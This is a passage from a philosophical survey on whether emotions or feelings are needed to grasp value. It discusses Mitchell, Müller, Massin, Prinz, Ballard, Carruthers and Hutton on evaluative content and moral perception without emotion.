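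Mitchell first argues that in typical cases the awareness has to be conscious and involve attention to the value. Defenders of the view say that emotions feel like responses to something significant, and that they make sense to the person who has them. An unconscious process in the brain can't explain this, because people can't experience themselves as responding to something absent from their experience. For the same reason, he thinks these defenders can't rely on appraisal theory in psychology, since the appraisals it describes are usually automatic and unconscious.

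Animals and infants seem to have emotions without being able to make evaluative judgements, which are conscious. Adults can also have emotions for which they lack the concepts. Mitchell imagines Mary, who grows up in a bare grey room, flies to the Grand Canyon at eighteen and is overcome with awe at the view. She can't first have judged it to be awesome, because she had never encountered anything like it and had no concept of awesomeness.

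Mitchell presents what amounts to a dilemma for the suggestion that Mary perceives the value before she feels the emotion. Some perceptions are clearly separate from emotion, but they don't seem to present the right value. A pilot who checks the runway before landing sees it with a concern for safety, but such perceptions are very common, usually lead to no emotion, and don't seem to present anything as fearsome. When a perception does present the right value, it no longer seems separate from the emotion. If a car suddenly swerves towards a pedestrian, she may well perceive danger, but she doesn't seem to perceive it calmly and then feel terror.

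The remaining suggestion is that we detect value through a special feeling that isn't an emotion. Kevin Mulligan supports it by pointing out that a joke can strike us as funny even when we don't react emotionally. Mitchell answers that we may be mildly amused without laughing. He also describes a conversation in which someone says that the *Mona Lisa* struck him as beautiful but didn't move him, and his friend accuses him of not making sense. This example is unconvincing, because a tired tourist could say the same thing and be understood. Massin similarly holds that on a gloomy day someone might grasp the beauty of a piece of music and remain unmoved.

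Mitchell also offers an alternative, using the example of someone who hears Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and is overcome with joy. Her joy can be a response to the music, since she heard it before she felt joy, but she may first represent the music's value through her joy. Similarly, Ana would respond to the supervisor's aim and the trainee's fear in the meeting, and through her indignation she would first represent them as adding up to a wrong. This avoids the supposed incoherence, provided that she can respond to those facts as reasons before she sees what is wrong with them.

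### Müller's answer to Mitchell

Müller thinks Mitchell has misunderstood the main reason for believing that awareness of value comes before emotion. The reason, according to Müller, is that we can't coherently describe someone as having an emotion about something unless we suppose that she is responding to its real or apparent value, not that emotions make sense to the people who have them. He compares emotions to thanking and criticising. Just as nobody can thank a neighbour without taking him to have done something beneficial, he argues, nobody can be indignant at a remark without taking it to be bad.

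If this is right, he doesn't need a full account of the earlier awareness before concluding that it exists. Some philosophers of language reason similarly about people who use a word correctly but can't state the rules for using it. They conclude that these speakers grasp the rules implicitly, although it is hard to say what implicit grasp is.

The comparison with thanking shows that an indignant person must take the remark to be bad, but not that she must do so before becoming indignant. To argue that she must, Müller relies on his claim that people become aware of their reasons through earlier, separate mental states. This claim is plausible for his own example, in which Mary sees a grey sky and then believes that it will rain, but Mitchell's alternative calls into question whether it is also true of emotions.

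Müller also responds to the example of the swerving car. He suggests that terror may follow the perception of danger too quickly for the pedestrian to notice the order. She can investigate later by imagining the car further away, slower or on a different course, and seeing which changes affect her terror. She may discover that she was frightened because the car was coming too fast for her to be sure of avoiding it. Müller recognises that she might invent a reason afterwards, but he thinks the risk is limited because she can't choose which features resonate with her terror.

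This procedure could show which features of the situation mattered to her, but not when they first appeared to her as a threat. She would get the same results if she felt terror in response to the car's speed and direction, and that terror first presented the car to her as dangerous. So Müller has shown that quick emotions are compatible with an earlier awareness of value, but not that she had that awareness.

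### A feeling of value that isn't an emotion

Vendrell Ferran (2021), in *Feeling as Consciousness of Value*, defends the special feeling that Mitchell rejects. She draws on early twentieth-century phenomenologists, including Scheler, von Hildebrand and Adolf Reinach. On her account, someone who sees an adult shouting at an innocent child can feel the unfairness without being indignant. Indignation may follow as a response to the unfairness already felt.

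Vendrell Ferran gives several reasons for distinguishing this value feeling from emotion. The same value can produce opposite emotions, as when one person admires something good and another envies it. Emotions also last and change over time, whereas feeling the unfairness happens all at once, like noticing something. And emotions can prevent people from grasping values, since someone who is very sad may fail to appreciate good news.

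Reinach made a related point about two men who feel the meanness of an action equally clearly but react to it differently. His example suggests that grasping meanness is not simply a matter of having a particular emotion. A perceptual theorist could reply that both men feel slight disapproval and that only their later reactions differ. Mitchell gives a similar reply that appeals to mild amusement.

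A value feeling depends on some other awareness of the object. Nobody can feel the beauty of a bouquet without seeing, remembering or imagining the flowers. The feeling can be more or less clear, and it acquaints the person with the value, which is different from knowing truths about it. People can, to some degree, lack sensitivity to value, which the phenomenologists called value blindness.

One objection is that nobody finds such a feeling when they introspect. Vendrell Ferran replies that the feeling is very brief and that the emotion following it usually draws our attention away. This would explain why the feeling is hard to find before an outburst of indignation, but it works less well when no emotion follows. If someone feels the unfairness of a decision and remains calm, no emotion distracts her from the feeling, so it should be easiest to find in such cases. Yet she may still struggle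 to say whether she felt the unfairness or simply noticed it.

Her reason for calling this state a feeling rather than a perception is also open to doubt. She holds that affective states present things in an evaluative light and perception doesn't, so a state that presents unfairness must be affective. But philosophers such as Audi, who believe that people can perceive moral properties, would reject this distinction. She also says that value feelings have no bodily component and are often neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which makes them unlike most of what people ordinarily call feelings.

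### Massin's reactive theory

Massin agrees that emotions are reactions to apparent value, but he doesn't require the value to appear through a feeling. On his theory, an emotion needs both a cognitive base and an evaluative base, which presents the emotion's object as having a value. Ana's evaluative base presents the remark as a wrong, and her indignation is an attitude she takes towards the remark for that reason.

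The evaluative base can be a perception, a feeling, a belief, a memory, an intuition or something imagined. A person may fear nuclear weapons because she believes they are dangerous. The theory therefore depends less on Vendrell Ferran's special feeling. It also avoids Mitchell's objection about animals, so long as animals have some evaluative base that doesn't require concepts.

Massin admits that the main difficulty for his theory is supporting the claim that people can apprehend values before having emotions. He treats the evaluative reasons people give for their emotions as strong evidence that they can. Someone who finds this earlier awareness mysterious can conclude instead that those reasons don't work as Massin thinks. Neither side has an independent way to detect the awareness, so the argument for position-taking is weaker than its defenders suggest.

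### Whether access to value would still need feeling

If Ana had to grasp the wrong before she could be indignant, then indignation isn't how people first become aware of wrongs, and someone who was never indignant could still recognize them. But a subject who felt nothing at all might be unable to, because the earlier grasp might itself be a feeling.

On Massin's theory, Ben's belief that the remark was cruel would be enough, at least on a given occasion, to supply an evaluative base for indignation, even though no indignation followed. But Massin doesn't explain where all such beliefs come from, so his theory leaves open whether Ben, or someone he learned from, first had to feel the value of something.

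On Vendrell Ferran's account, people experience values only by feeling them. Yet she accepts that someone who had never experienced unfairness could learn about it from books or other people, and judge correctly that punishing an innocent person is unfair. So someone without value feelings could know that particular acts were unfair without being acquainted with unfairness. And if value feelings needn't be pleasant, unpleasant, attractive or repellent, acquaintance may require some kind of conscious experience but not affect.

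Feeling might also be necessary indirectly. On Mueller's account, a person grasps how something bears on her concerns before she has an emotion about it. Even if that grasp isn't felt, she must have concerns, and some of them, such as attachment to a friend, seem to include a tendency to feel pleased or distressed by what happens. A subject with no capacity for feeling couldn't have those concerns. But Mueller also counts needs and preferences as concerns, and it is less obvious that these require feeling.

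## Whether an emotion's evaluative content depends on how it feels

Suppose Ana's indignation does represent the supervisor's remark as a wrong. Attitudinal theorists deny this. Grzankowski, in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, finds the main considerations on both sides wanting and thinks empirical evidence could decide between them. But if her indignation does represent the wrong, we can ask whether it could do so without feeling the way it does. Someone who thinks the content depends on the feeling might mean one of three things:

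- *The feeling constitutes the content.* Ana's indignation presents the remark as a wrong at least partly by feeling as it does, so no state without that feeling could present the remark in the same way.
- *The feeling normally carries the content.* In people, feelings represent wrongs much as a shout conveys a warning. A printed sign could convey the same warning, and an unfelt state might represent the same wrong.
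- *The feeling merely accompanies the content.* Some other state of Ana's represents the wrong, and the feeling comes along with it, like the hum of a fridge that is keeping the milk cold.

### Prinz on representing danger through the body

According to tracking accounts of mental representation, a state represents danger if it has the function of responding to danger. A fuel gauge represents the amount of petrol in a tank in roughly the same way, because someone built its needle to respond to that amount.

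Jesse Prinz applied this idea to emotions in his 2004 book *Gut Reactions*, drawing on the philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan. Pineda, in *Are Emotions Valent Embodied Appraisals?*, sets out the theory in detail before criticising it. In a simple case of fear, it works as follows:

1. A walker comes across a snake, which is one of the things that humans have evolved to react to.
2. Her heart races and her muscles tense, which prepares her to run.
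3. She perceives these changes in her body, and this perception is her fear.
4. Her fear *registers* the bodily changes, because they reliably cause it.
5. But her fear *represents* danger, because its function is to carry information about danger.

The third step comes from William James, who asked people to imagine a strong emotion and then subtract every bodily feeling from it. He thought nothing we would recognise as the emotion would remain. Prinz (2003), in *Emotion, Psychosemantics, and Embodied Appraisals*, admits that this argument isn't decisive. It shows that the body contributes to how emotions feel, but the feeling might be only an effect of the emotion.

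Prinz departs from James at the fifth step. If fear represented only a racing heart, running from the snake out of fear would make little sense. Prinz therefore says that a mental state represents whatever it is "set up to be set off by". On this view, emotions represent what the psychologist Richard Lazarus called core relational themes, which are the ways a situation bears on the well-being of the person or animal in it. These themes are much the same as the formal objects of emotions, such as danger for fear.

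Prinz compares this with how we think about dogs. He holds that having a certain genome makes an animal a dog, but none of us can detect a genome. We detect four legs and barking, which the genome causes, and so our concept is about dogs. Similarly, fear can be about danger although it directly detects only a change in the body.

Indignation takes longer to explain, because Prinz thinks only a few emotions are basic. The others arise when basic emotions blend, or when people come to have a basic emotion in response to new kinds of situation. Pineda points out that in all these cases the bodily changes follow an appraisal of the situation. If so, Ana's appraisal of the remark may already have represented the wrong, in which case the feeling would have added nothing to what she represented.

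### The same content without the feeling

Prinz illustrates his theory with a fuzz buster, a device that beeps when a car enters an area where the police are using radar. The beep represents radar because radar reliably causes it and the manufacturer designed it to respond to radar, not because anything about the beep describes radar. A flashing light with the same cause and purpose would represent radar equally well.

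On Prinz's theory, a state with no bodily feeling could represent danger if it had the same function as fear. It wouldn't be fear, because he thinks fear must be a perception of the body, but it would have the same evaluative content. Even a perception of the body might not need to be felt. Prinz reports that the neurologist Antonio Damasio counts an unconscious response to bodily changes as an emotional response. Prinz's theory therefore supports the claim that feeling normally carries evaluative content, but not the claim that feeling constitutes that content.

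Prinz later had doubts about theories of this kind. In a 2017 paper with Daniel Shargel, he objected that they treat mental states as "no more than arbitrary symbols", and that someone could easily represent the same content without any bodily change. Brian Ballard argues in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* (2024) that these are separate objections. He takes the one about arbitrary symbols seriously, but he doesn't think it matters that the same content could occur without a bodily change, because this happens whenever we merely believe that something is dangerous. This seems right, and Ben's belief about the remark looks like another example.

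Pineda also objects that Prinz's theory leaves it unclear how fear could have acquired the function of responding to danger. Natural selection preserves a trait because of its effects, and the most obvious useful effect of fear is to prepare us to escape. But on Prinz's theory, fear is the perception of the body's preparations, so the body is already prepared before the fear begins. Perhaps fear is useful because it monitors the body and makes our behaviour more flexible. Pineda replies that its function would then be to inform us about the body, which Prinz denies.

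Prinz might answer that fear has other useful effects. A frightened walker may take a different path next week, which benefits her because there was a snake on the old one, not because her heart raced. That would give fear the right function, provided that her fear, and not just her sight of the snake, taught her to avoid the old path.

Moral properties raise a further difficulty. On a tracking account, wrongs must cause indignation, but Ballard notes that if values have no causal powers, it is mysterious how our emotions could track them. Prinz could say that the base features of a remark, such as the supervisor's aim, cause the indignation. But he would then have to explain why the indignation represents the wrong and not just that aim, or the laughter that often goes with it.

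### Montague and Taylor on felt content

Other philosophers think that how an emotion feels at least partly determines what it represents. Montague, in *Evaluative Phenomenology and Evaluative Content*, argues that how a conscious emotion feels is logically connected to its content, and that the two don't merely occur together.

*Emotion and Evaluative Phenomenology* claims that every emotion has a distinctive felt character, called evaluative phenomenology, which differs from bodily sensation and from whatever it is like to make a judgement. We can judge that someone's death is sad without feeling anything about it, or we can feel its sadness. The paper accepts that the judgement, if conscious, is also an experience that represents value, but holds that feeling the sadness is a different kind of experience of value. In emotional experiences like this, being sad, joyous or disgusting seems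 to be an objective property of the thing itself.

Montague's contrast suggests that feeling affects how the death appears, but it also includes a case in which someone represents the death as sad without feeling sad. Montague restricts her claim to conscious emotions, so if unconscious states can represent value, it doesn't apply to them. Milona (2021) restricts the perceptual theory in the same way, setting aside, for example, the love a person still has for someone while asleep.

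Taylor (2010), in *Affective Perception*, defends a similar claim about bodily feelings, which he compares to touch. When we run a hand along a rough wall, we feel both the wall and something in our skin. Taylor thinks the churning stomach of a frightened person is likewise a feeling *of* the thing that frightens her. He holds that we can't fully describe how her body feels without mentioning the frightening thing, or what she is feeling without mentioning her body.

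The point about description may not show much. Wine tasters often can't describe a taste without mentioning blackcurrants, but the taste needn't represent blackcurrants. And Whiting, who finds only an edgy sensation in his fear, would presumably say he *has* described how his body feels.

Even if Montague is right that the feeling and the content are inseparable, it is hard to say how the feeling provides the content. Vanello (2018) argues that her account is open to the same objections as qualia theories, on which the felt character of an experience belongs to the experience and not to what it represents. If Ana's jolt of indignation is just a feature of her experience, we still need to know how it makes her aware of anything about the remark. Montague can answer that the jolt is evaluative from the start, but this restates her claim without explaining it.

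Mitchell, in *Affective Representation and Affective Attitudes*, describes a felt attitude, positive or negative, as the vehicle that represents something as good or bad. A vehicle is whatever does the representing, like the ink on a printed sign. But the feeling seems to do more than carry the content. Mitchell also thinks it makes emotions represent value in a distinctive way, so if something unfelt took its place, the value would no longer appear in that way.

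### Ballard's inverted creature

Ballard's own objection to Prinz is that an emotion seems suited to a particular value because of how it feels, whereas a radar detector's beep could have represented anything, including the absence of police radar. Disgust seems suited to rotten meat, but it would be a strange way to experience the beauty of a lake. Ballard calls this the naturalness datum. It is weaker than Deonna and Teroni's claim that amusement couldn't intelligibly make danger manifest to us, because it concerns only which feelings are naturally well suited to which values.

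Ballard rejects the explanation that feelings suit values because of what they move us to do. On that explanation, disgust suits rotten meat because it makes us recoil, which is a sensible response. In a thought experiment, Ballard imagines emotionally inverted creatures, whose feelings are reversed but whose motivations are normal.

A creature might see a lake at sunset and feel the disgust we feel on opening a box of spoiled chicken, except that this feeling makes it want to sit and gaze at the lake for an hour. The creature responds to beauty and behaves appropriately towards it. But disgust still seems a peculiar way to experience beauty, so appropriate behaviour can't be what makes a feeling suit a value.

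The case is also a problem for Prinz. If the creature's disgust had evolved to respond to beauty, his theory would imply that this disgust represents beauty just as our fear represents danger. The theory wouldn't explain why it seems natural to pair fear with danger but not disgust with beauty.

Ballard considers three main objections to the thought experiment.

The first is that such a creature is impossible, because an emotion's pleasantness or unpleasantness can't be separated from how it moves us. Ballard answers with the pity that readers feel for Anna Karenina, which is unpleasant but doesn't motivate them as pity for a real person would. The philosopher Kendall Walton thinks this isn't real pity, but Ballard replies that this doesn't matter as long as it is unpleasant in the same way. He also cites evidence that liking something and wanting it depend on independent systems in the brain.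 But these examples show only that a feeling can occur without its usual motivation. The creature's disgust comes with roughly the opposite of its usual motivation, and pity for Anna doesn't make readers enjoy her misery.

Another objection is that the case begs the question against theories that reduce felt character to something else. If the feeling of disgust is just the role it plays in behaviour, a feeling that played the role of admiration would be admiration. Ballard points out that some functionalists about emotion use an emotion's role to distinguish it from other mental states, without claiming that the role explains how it feels. Other philosophers explain felt character partly by how an experience presents its content. Ballard can ask them why disgust would be such an unnatural way of presenting beauty. But someone who does reduce the feeling to its role has no reason to accept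 the case.

The last objection is that the datum may not hold for every emotion. Ballard's challenge would remain, because we would still want to explain why some emotions seem to suit their values. But the objection matters for moral properties. The unpleasantness of indignation may suit something bad, but it is less obvious that the feeling suits a moral wrong better than it suits a personal insult. If it doesn't, we can learn little from the datum about how anyone represents cruelty.

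Perhaps the pairing also seems unnatural only because it is unfamiliar. A green stop sign would look wrong to most drivers, even though red is a convention. The inverted creature might find our delight in lakes just as peculiar. But the link between unpleasant feelings and bad things does seem to be more than a habit, since unpleasantness is itself something we would usually rather avoid.

### Ballard's argument against the perceptual theory

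Ballard turns the datum into an argument against every version of the perceptual theory. He sets it out in ten steps, several of which only draw out what follows from the others. In a shorter form, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the perceptual theory is true.
2. Then it explains why certain feelings suit certain values.
3. The explanation must appeal either to features of emotions that help determine what they represent or to features that don't.
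4. Features that don't help determine what emotions represent can't explain it.
5. Features that do help determine this can't explain it either.
6. So the perceptual theory is false.

On Prinz's theory, what fear represents depends on its function, not on how it feels. The fuzz buster case suggests that function alone doesn't explain why a feeling suits a value, and the inverted creature case suggests that motivation doesn't either.

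A perceptual theorist could reject the second step. Orange seems warm to many people, but a theory of colour vision can be true without explaining why. The comparison isn't perfect, because perceptual theorists think that feelings present values, so it is fair to ask them why particular feelings present particular values. But a theory that leaves this question unanswered could be incomplete without being false.

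Ballard explores a way of rejecting the fifth step. Iconic representations, such as portraits and maps, resemble what they represent or share some of its structure. If feelings represented values iconically, their felt character would help determine their content and explain why the feelings suit that content. Ballard mentions that Robert Nozick proposed a version of this idea. Ballard considers his own proposal modest because it doesn't claim that all mental content comes from felt character. The full argument is therefore best read as a challenge to perceptual theorists, which is how his abstract presents it.

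The resemblance between a feeling and a value is hard to specify. Fear can grow with the danger, but a radar's beep can also get louder as a car approaches. Unpleasantness may resemble badness, since it is bad to undergo. But fear, grief and disgust are all unpleasant, so this wouldn't explain why fear suits danger and grief suits loss.

Ballard's datum counts against the idea that feelings carry evaluative content arbitrarily, but it doesn't establish that only feelings can carry it. Even if someone found the right resemblance, values might also be represented by something that lacks it, just as a woman's name represents her without resembling her the way a portrait does.

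### Carruthers on valence

Most emotions are pleasant or unpleasant, so it may help to ask what this valence contributes. Carruthers (2023) compares two theories in *On Valence*. According to imperativism, valence is a command about the experience it belongs to. In Barlassina and Hayward's version, a pleasant experience contains the command "more of me!" and an unpleasant one contains "less of me!" According to evaluativism, which Carruthers defends, valence represents things as good or bad to some degree. This doesn't require the concepts of good and bad, just as we can sense that one crowd is larger than another without counting.

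Suppose a bear approaches a hiker. Imperativists hold that the unpleasantness of her fear is a command to get rid of that experience, while evaluativists hold that it represents the bear as bad. Carruthers warns that if valence is the basis of all our decisions, the imperativist theory implies that we always act to secure or avoid experiences of our own. Ana, for example, would be objecting to the supervisor's remark to relieve her own indignation.

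Carruthers uses "good" and "bad" to mean good or bad for survival and reproduction. Injury, nausea and signs of immediate danger have harmed our ancestors for so long that we find them unpleasant from birth. He adds signs of hatred or disrespect from other members of the community to this list. We learn to find other things unpleasant by connecting them with these. For example, someone who is violently sick after eating a chicken salad may be unable to face chicken for weeks.

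His main argument for evaluativism is a tracking argument. Valence carries information about what is good or bad for the organism, and that is why it guides decisions and learning as it does. On the leading tracking accounts of representation, this is enough for valence to *represent* what is good or bad for the organism. An imperativist could say that valence is also a command, but would then have to show that the command explains something further.

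Carruthers doubts that an emotion's evaluative content depends on how the emotion feels. Suppose someone expects an apple to be fairly nice and it turns out to be delicious. Her brain registers the difference and raises the value it stores for apples. If the apple is disappointing, the stored value goes down. This explanation works without assuming that she also stores the strength of a command to continue eating.

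He also cites evidence from neuroscience. If valence were a command to do something, we would expect to find it near the brain areas that plan actions or keep track of goals. Researchers instead find positive valence mainly in networks that connect the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, with the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. Negative valence mostly involves the amygdala, the anterior insula and different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. This evidence is weaker because it depends on assumptions about where in the brain a very general command would be processed.

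Attention provides a better test. People often can't help looking at a gruesome accident. If their horror contained the command "less of me!", it should make them look away. If it instead represents the scene as bad, that would explain why they keep looking, because bad things are important to know about.

Barlassina and Hayward reply that a depressed person may feel bad without anything in particular seeming bad to her. Carruthers answers that nothing seems good to her, and that this itself seems bad to her. In another counterexample, from Barlassina, a crowd applauds a general and a saint, and both feel pride. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified by it. Carruthers says the saint also evaluates his own pride, as a betrayal of his ideal of humility. These answers are plausible, but if Carruthers can always add another evaluation, it is hard to see what would count against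 his theory.

His theory allows valence to be unconscious. He describes a bored proof-reader who comes across the word "island" and suddenly starts thinking about a Caribbean holiday. On his account, the word first stirred memories that she wasn't aware of, and their positive valence drew her attention to them. If so, an unfelt state represented the holiday as good. People who think valence has to be felt would deny that this state was valence, but they would still have to explain why it doesn't represent value, given that it drew her attention to the memories.

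Carruthers's account partly supports Ballard's thought experiment and partly challenges it. He thinks that valence and the urge to act are separate results of the same appraisal, which helps explain how they could be mismatched. But he also thinks that valence guides decisions and learning. If the inverted creature learns to prefer lakes and keeps choosing to visit them, something in it represents lakes as good. On his theory, that representation would be positive valence even if it felt disgusting, though a positive signal may not be able to feel that way.

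Evaluativism about valence can't by itself explain how emotions could represent moral properties, though. Valence represents things only as good or bad, so it can't distinguish cruelty from unfairness or from a bad smell. It also represents what is good or bad for the organism. The trainee's distress might accurately represent the supervisor's disrespect as bad for her. But mocking a rival may often have benefited our ancestors, so a colleague's enjoyment of the remark might be accurate in the same sense. If Ana's indignation represents a moral wrong, that content must come from more than its valence.

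### What would rule out unfelt representation of value

Appraisal theories in psychology provide the best support for the claim that feeling merely accompanies evaluative content. As Pineda describes them, an emotional episode begins when someone evaluates a situation in several respects, such as whether it matters to her goals, whether it helps or hinders them, and how well she can cope with it. The trainee might evaluate the remark as a threat to her reputation that she can't do anything about. This evaluation changes her body, her expression and her readiness to act, and she consciously feels the emotion only after these changes. If this order is right, she represents the remark as bad for her before she feels the emotion.

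But the conscious feeling in these theories represents most of what came before it, so it might represent the remark as bad a second time, in a new way. The order of events suggests that something besides the feeling has evaluative content, but it doesn't show that the feeling has none.

If feeling only accompanies or carries an emotion's evaluative content, then a state can clearly represent value without being felt. Whether an artificial signal could do so would depend on its function, and perhaps on its history.

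The claim that feeling constitutes content does not rule this out in the form that Montague and Taylor defend. If they are right, nobody could be in Ana's state without feeling it, but Ben could still represent the cruelty of the remark by believing that it was cruel. Montague likewise allows that we can judge a death to be sad and feel nothing. Taylor thinks that some properties depend on our emotional responses, and that we can perceive them only by responding. Someone who doesn't respond could still believe that a thing has such a property, just as a colour-blind man can believe that a jacket is red even if its redness depends on how it looks to other people.

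To rule out all unfelt representation of value, someone would have to show that evaluative beliefs also get their content from feeling. This is most plausible for concepts such as *disgusting*, which we would probably explain to a child by pointing to the feeling. It is less plausible for *cruel*, which we would explain partly by talking about people who hurt others on purpose or don't care that they do. Even if every evaluative concept originally came from feeling, this would rule out only a subject whose concepts had no connection to anyone's feelings, including those of the people it learned from.

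## Moral perception without emotion

Ben can believe that the remark was cruel without feeling indignant, but he had to work it out from what he knew about the supervisor. The remark struck Ana as cruel straight away. If a remark could strike someone that way without any emotion, people might have something like moral perception that doesn't depend on affect.

### Hearing a remark as cruel

A skilled forester seems to recognize a Scots pine without having to work out what kind of tree it is. Some philosophers think her visual experience itself presents the tree as a Scots pine. Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, uses this example to explain the idea that the senses could also present moral properties. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, call this idea contentful moral perception. If it is right, someone at the meeting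 could hear the remark as cruel without feeling any emotion, just as literally as she hears it as English.

The idea is attractive partly because most people don't seem to learn about morality from general principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when we advise a friend to end a relationship, we usually think of relationships we have been in ourselves. If the senses can present an act as wrong, we learn about wrongs much as we learn that a cat is in the room, without a special faculty.

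One objection is that we can perceive only what we are in causal contact with, and moral properties may not cause anything. Justin McBrayer replies that this objection can be answered on each of the main realist accounts of moral properties. If cruelty is like a colour, we are in contact with it through the features that produce our experience, as we are with the brownness of a chair. If cruelty is a natural property, it can have effects like any other. If it is neither, it still supervenes on natural features, and because we perceive those features, it is no accident that our beliefs about cruelty are true. This last answer assumes that we can perceive a property by perceiving what it supervenes on, which the objector doubts.

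Another objection is that moral properties have no characteristic look or sound. McBrayer answers that many things we can plainly see have no single look either. A car looks different from different sides. But the trainee's case is harder. In a second meeting, a supervisor might say the same words in the same warm tone and mean them. Recordings of the two remarks could be indistinguishable, although only one was cruel.

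A defender could say that what we hear depends on what we already know. Hutton (2024), in *Emotion-enriched moral perception*, gives the example of sine-wave speech. A listener hears a clip that sounds like a jumble of whistles, then an ordinary recording of someone saying a sentence, and then the first clip again. This time she hears the whistles as words. Hutton treats this as a case of cognitive penetration, in which a background mental state directly affects the content of a perception rather than just changing where the person looks or listens. Similarly, someone who knew about the supervisor's earlier jokes might hear mockery in a tone that sounded kind to everybody else.

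Hearing cruelty takes more than hearing mockery, though, and the listener's moral beliefs are the obvious source of the extra content. In Hutton's example, Julia has come to believe, through a faulty inference, that homosexuality is wrong, so when she sees two men kissing, she sees the kiss as wrong. Her experience doesn't seem to support the belief that shaped it, just as a sneer Ben sees because he already thinks the supervisor is a bully wouldn't seem to support that opinion. So if moral beliefs give our perceptions their moral content, those perceptions can't explain how any moral belief first became justified.

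Werner has argued elsewhere that perceptual systems might instead learn to represent moral properties without help from moral beliefs. This would be moral perception without emotion, but there is little evidence that it happens. Adaptation effects, in which exposure to one thing changes how the next one looks, support other claims about rich perception, but Hutton notes that nobody has found them for moral properties. Werner also appealed to the difference between experiencing an act as wrong and experiencing only its other features, but by his own account, an emotion might explain that difference.

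### Attention to what matters morally

Vance and Werner recommend a more modest view, which they call attentional moral perception. It makes two claims:

1. Perceptual attention tends to be sensitive to "moral difference-makers", the features around us that make a moral difference in the situation.
2. These patterns of attention influence moral thinking, so changing what people attend to can change their judgements and decisions.

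Difference-makers are mostly base features, such as someone's wincing in pain. Almost anything perceptible can make a moral difference in the right context. A red light does when a driver ignores it and hits a pedestrian, but the redness of a jacket usually doesn't. No moral property has to appear in anyone's experience.

Their main example comes from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman with two full shopping bags is standing near them. John sees her but pays her little attention. Joan is aware that the woman is uncomfortable, so she knows to offer her seat. In the meeting, someone like Joan would look at the trainee while her colleagues looked at the figures on the screen. She would notice the glance at the supervisor before the laugh, and the strain in the laugh.

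Vance and Werner think attention explains why virtuous people notice morally relevant features that others overlook, make fewer mistakes about those features, and recognise that a situation calls for moral thought before applying any theory to it. Someone with all three abilities would hear that the trainee's laugh was nervous and realise that the moment was more than an awkward joke. There is also some evidence that attention affects what people do. In one experiment, people choosing under time pressure were more or less generous depending on whose payoff they had to look at first.

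So attention can be morally important without affect. But perceptual attention can only pick out what is there to see or hear. Hutton gives the example of a remark containing a racist dog whistle. A listener can't assess the remark without knowing something about social relations and how people have come to use the phrase. In the meeting, perceptual attention likewise can't pick out the earlier jokes or next week's assessment, which Ben knew about from memory.

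### Hutton's objections to the attentional view

Hutton argues that attention can't explain moral knowledge even when all the relevant features are perceptible. Attention makes us aware of non-moral facts, such as that the trainee is frightened. With a few trivial exceptions, no valid inference leads from purely non-moral premises to a moral conclusion. So a person who has noticed everything relevant still needs some other capacity to become aware that the remark was cruel.

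Vance and Werner say that attending to difference-makers allows people to detect moral properties indirectly, much as attending to edges helps us recognise surfaces. The comparison seems to support Hutton. We recognise the surface because the visual system then represents a surface, but on the attentional view nothing in perception represents cruelty. Vance and Werner could answer that they only meant to explain what virtuous people notice, and that moral beliefs or some other capacity can account for moral knowledge. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves attention as preparation for moral perception.

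A more interesting reply is that the same gap exists for emotions. On Hutton's positive view, a good upbringing trains people to respond to wrong-making features with fitting emotions, which then justify moral beliefs without any inference from non-moral premises. If training can produce fitting emotions, it could presumably also produce correct judgements in people who feel nothing.

Hutton's explanation of how emotions lead to knowledge strengthens this reply. He argues that basing beliefs on emotions can be a reliable habit even if the emotions are somewhat unreliable, so long as the person notices reasons to doubt them. Suppose that six of Ana's last ten moral emotions were unfitting, but that in five of those six cases she noticed a reason for doubt and formed no belief. She would have formed five beliefs, four of them true. The same calculation would apply to a person whose unfelt first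 impressions were often wrong but who was good at spotting the wrong ones. Hutton can say that anger makes something *seem* an offence to the person who feels it, which a mere tendency to judge does not. But then his explanation depends on the seeming, and we would need a further argument that only emotions can supply it.

His other objection concerns experiences that overturn a person's moral beliefs. As a young man, Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress that sometimes justified capital punishment. Then, at an execution in Paris, he saw the heads come away from the bodies and heard them thump into the box, and he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify it. Hutton points out that Tolstoy already knew what a guillotine does. If the execution had only drawn his attention to such facts, he should have applied his theory to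 them and gone on believing in it. Something must have presented the killing to him as wrong, and Hutton thinks it was an emotion.

Perhaps Tolstoy also believed, less explicitly, that it is terrible to kill someone who is helpless. He could have ignored this belief while he discussed progress in the abstract, then found it impossible to ignore when he saw the execution. On this explanation, attention changed which of his moral beliefs prevailed without giving him new facts or a new moral perception. Hutton thinks it would be ad hoc to claim that prior moral beliefs can explain every conversion. That seems right, but they may be able to explain Tolstoy's.

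Even if it is, the objection requires only some state that presents the execution as wrong. He might simply have been struck by the thought that no theory could justify it. His phrase about his whole being suggests that there was more to it than a thought, but he wrote it in retrospect, after he had given up the theory.

Hutton also suggests that emotion produces the right kind of attention. If emotions hold attention on their objects, as Brady also thinks, someone whose emotions are fitting will tend to notice what matters. This is plausible for Ana, but it doesn't follow that only emotion could direct attention well. In *Seeing Wrongness*, Toribio (2024) argues that we should explain moral attention by salience structures, an idea she takes from Jessie Munton's work on prejudice. A person has a salience structure when some information is more accessible to them than other information. A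 prejudiced person's information is unduly organised around categories such as race, while a virtuous person's is organised around moral ones. Feelings may well help to build such a structure, but so might instruction, practice or a job handling complaints.

### Perception enriched by emotion

Emotion might affect more than where people look. In the essay "A Hanging", George Orwell describes a prisoner stepping aside to avoid a puddle on the way to the gallows, and says that at this moment he saw the "unspeakable wrongness" of cutting a life short. Hutton proposes that this could be literally true. It would happen in the following way:

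1. Orwell sees that he and the others are about to end a healthy man's life.
2. He feels a stab of guilt.
3. The guilt penetrates his visual experience, so that he sees what they are doing as wrong.
4. On the basis of this experience, he believes that it is wrong.

The proposal that emotions enrich perception avoids two problems that arise if moral beliefs enrich it instead. Orwell says he had never realised until then what it means to destroy a healthy man, so a belief he already held can't easily explain what he saw. Guilt can explain it, because emotions often conflict with beliefs. The proposal also seems to avoid the regress in Julia's case, since the moral content doesn't come from a prior moral belief.

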